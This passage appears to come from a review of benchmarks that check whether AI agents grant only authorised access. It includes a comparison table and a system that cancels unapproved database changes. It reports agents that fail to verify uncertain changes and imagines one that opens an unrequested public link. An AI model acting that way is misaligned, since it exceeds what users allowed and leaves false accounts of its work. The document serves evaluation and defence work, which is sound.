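Other benchmarks test access more directly. Li and colleagues include tasks in which an employee requests access to an internal application, and the grader checks that the agent granted no unauthorised privileges. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) inspects stored OAuth permissions and checks that a removed connection is gone from the database.

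*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an obstacle that would suit a sharing test. When the agent first tries to make a change, it gets an unclear reply and has to find out whether the change took effect. In 235 of 310 such runs, the agent neither checked the result successfully nor completed a related retry. On a sharing page, the agent might assume that adding Ana had failed and also open a public link.

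| Benchmark | Parts of the test it implements | Main gap for access changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Diff, by Pysklo and colleagues | Full recordings before and after; any unexplained change fails | Misses changes the agent later reverses |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | A log of changes minus an authorised set; a count of needless questions | Doesn't score the final report |
| LegacyWorld, by Reintjes and colleagues | Recordings before and after for agents that use the screen; a check of claimed success | Covers Windows programs, not account security |
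| NFTBench, by Wang and colleagues | A check of every step; paired conditions; technical faults; needless refusals | Covers blockchain permissions only |
| ThinkingBox, by Li and colleagues | Final state and side effects; a simulated user; 20 repeats | Checks the final response in only 30 of 507 tasks |
| AGIBenchmark, by Zhu and colleagues | Final state and log; unclear replies; separate checks of the agent's evidence | Isn't about access settings |

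None of the benchmarks in the table records all the sign-in methods, recovery settings and connected apps of an online account. A company that hosts accounts could build a test that does, using its own database. A developer who makes only the agent would depend on the settings and logs the service makes available, and might have to build a simulated service to get a complete record.

A host could also make the comparison before a change takes effect. Zhang and colleagues built a system that holds database changes as provisional, compares them with the approved ones, and cancels them if they don't match. On 206 public tasks, it accepted every correct run and prevented every incorrect change they tested. A file-sharing service could use the same method to save Ana's viewer role and reject the public link. The method wouldn't work for a message or payment that has already left the system.
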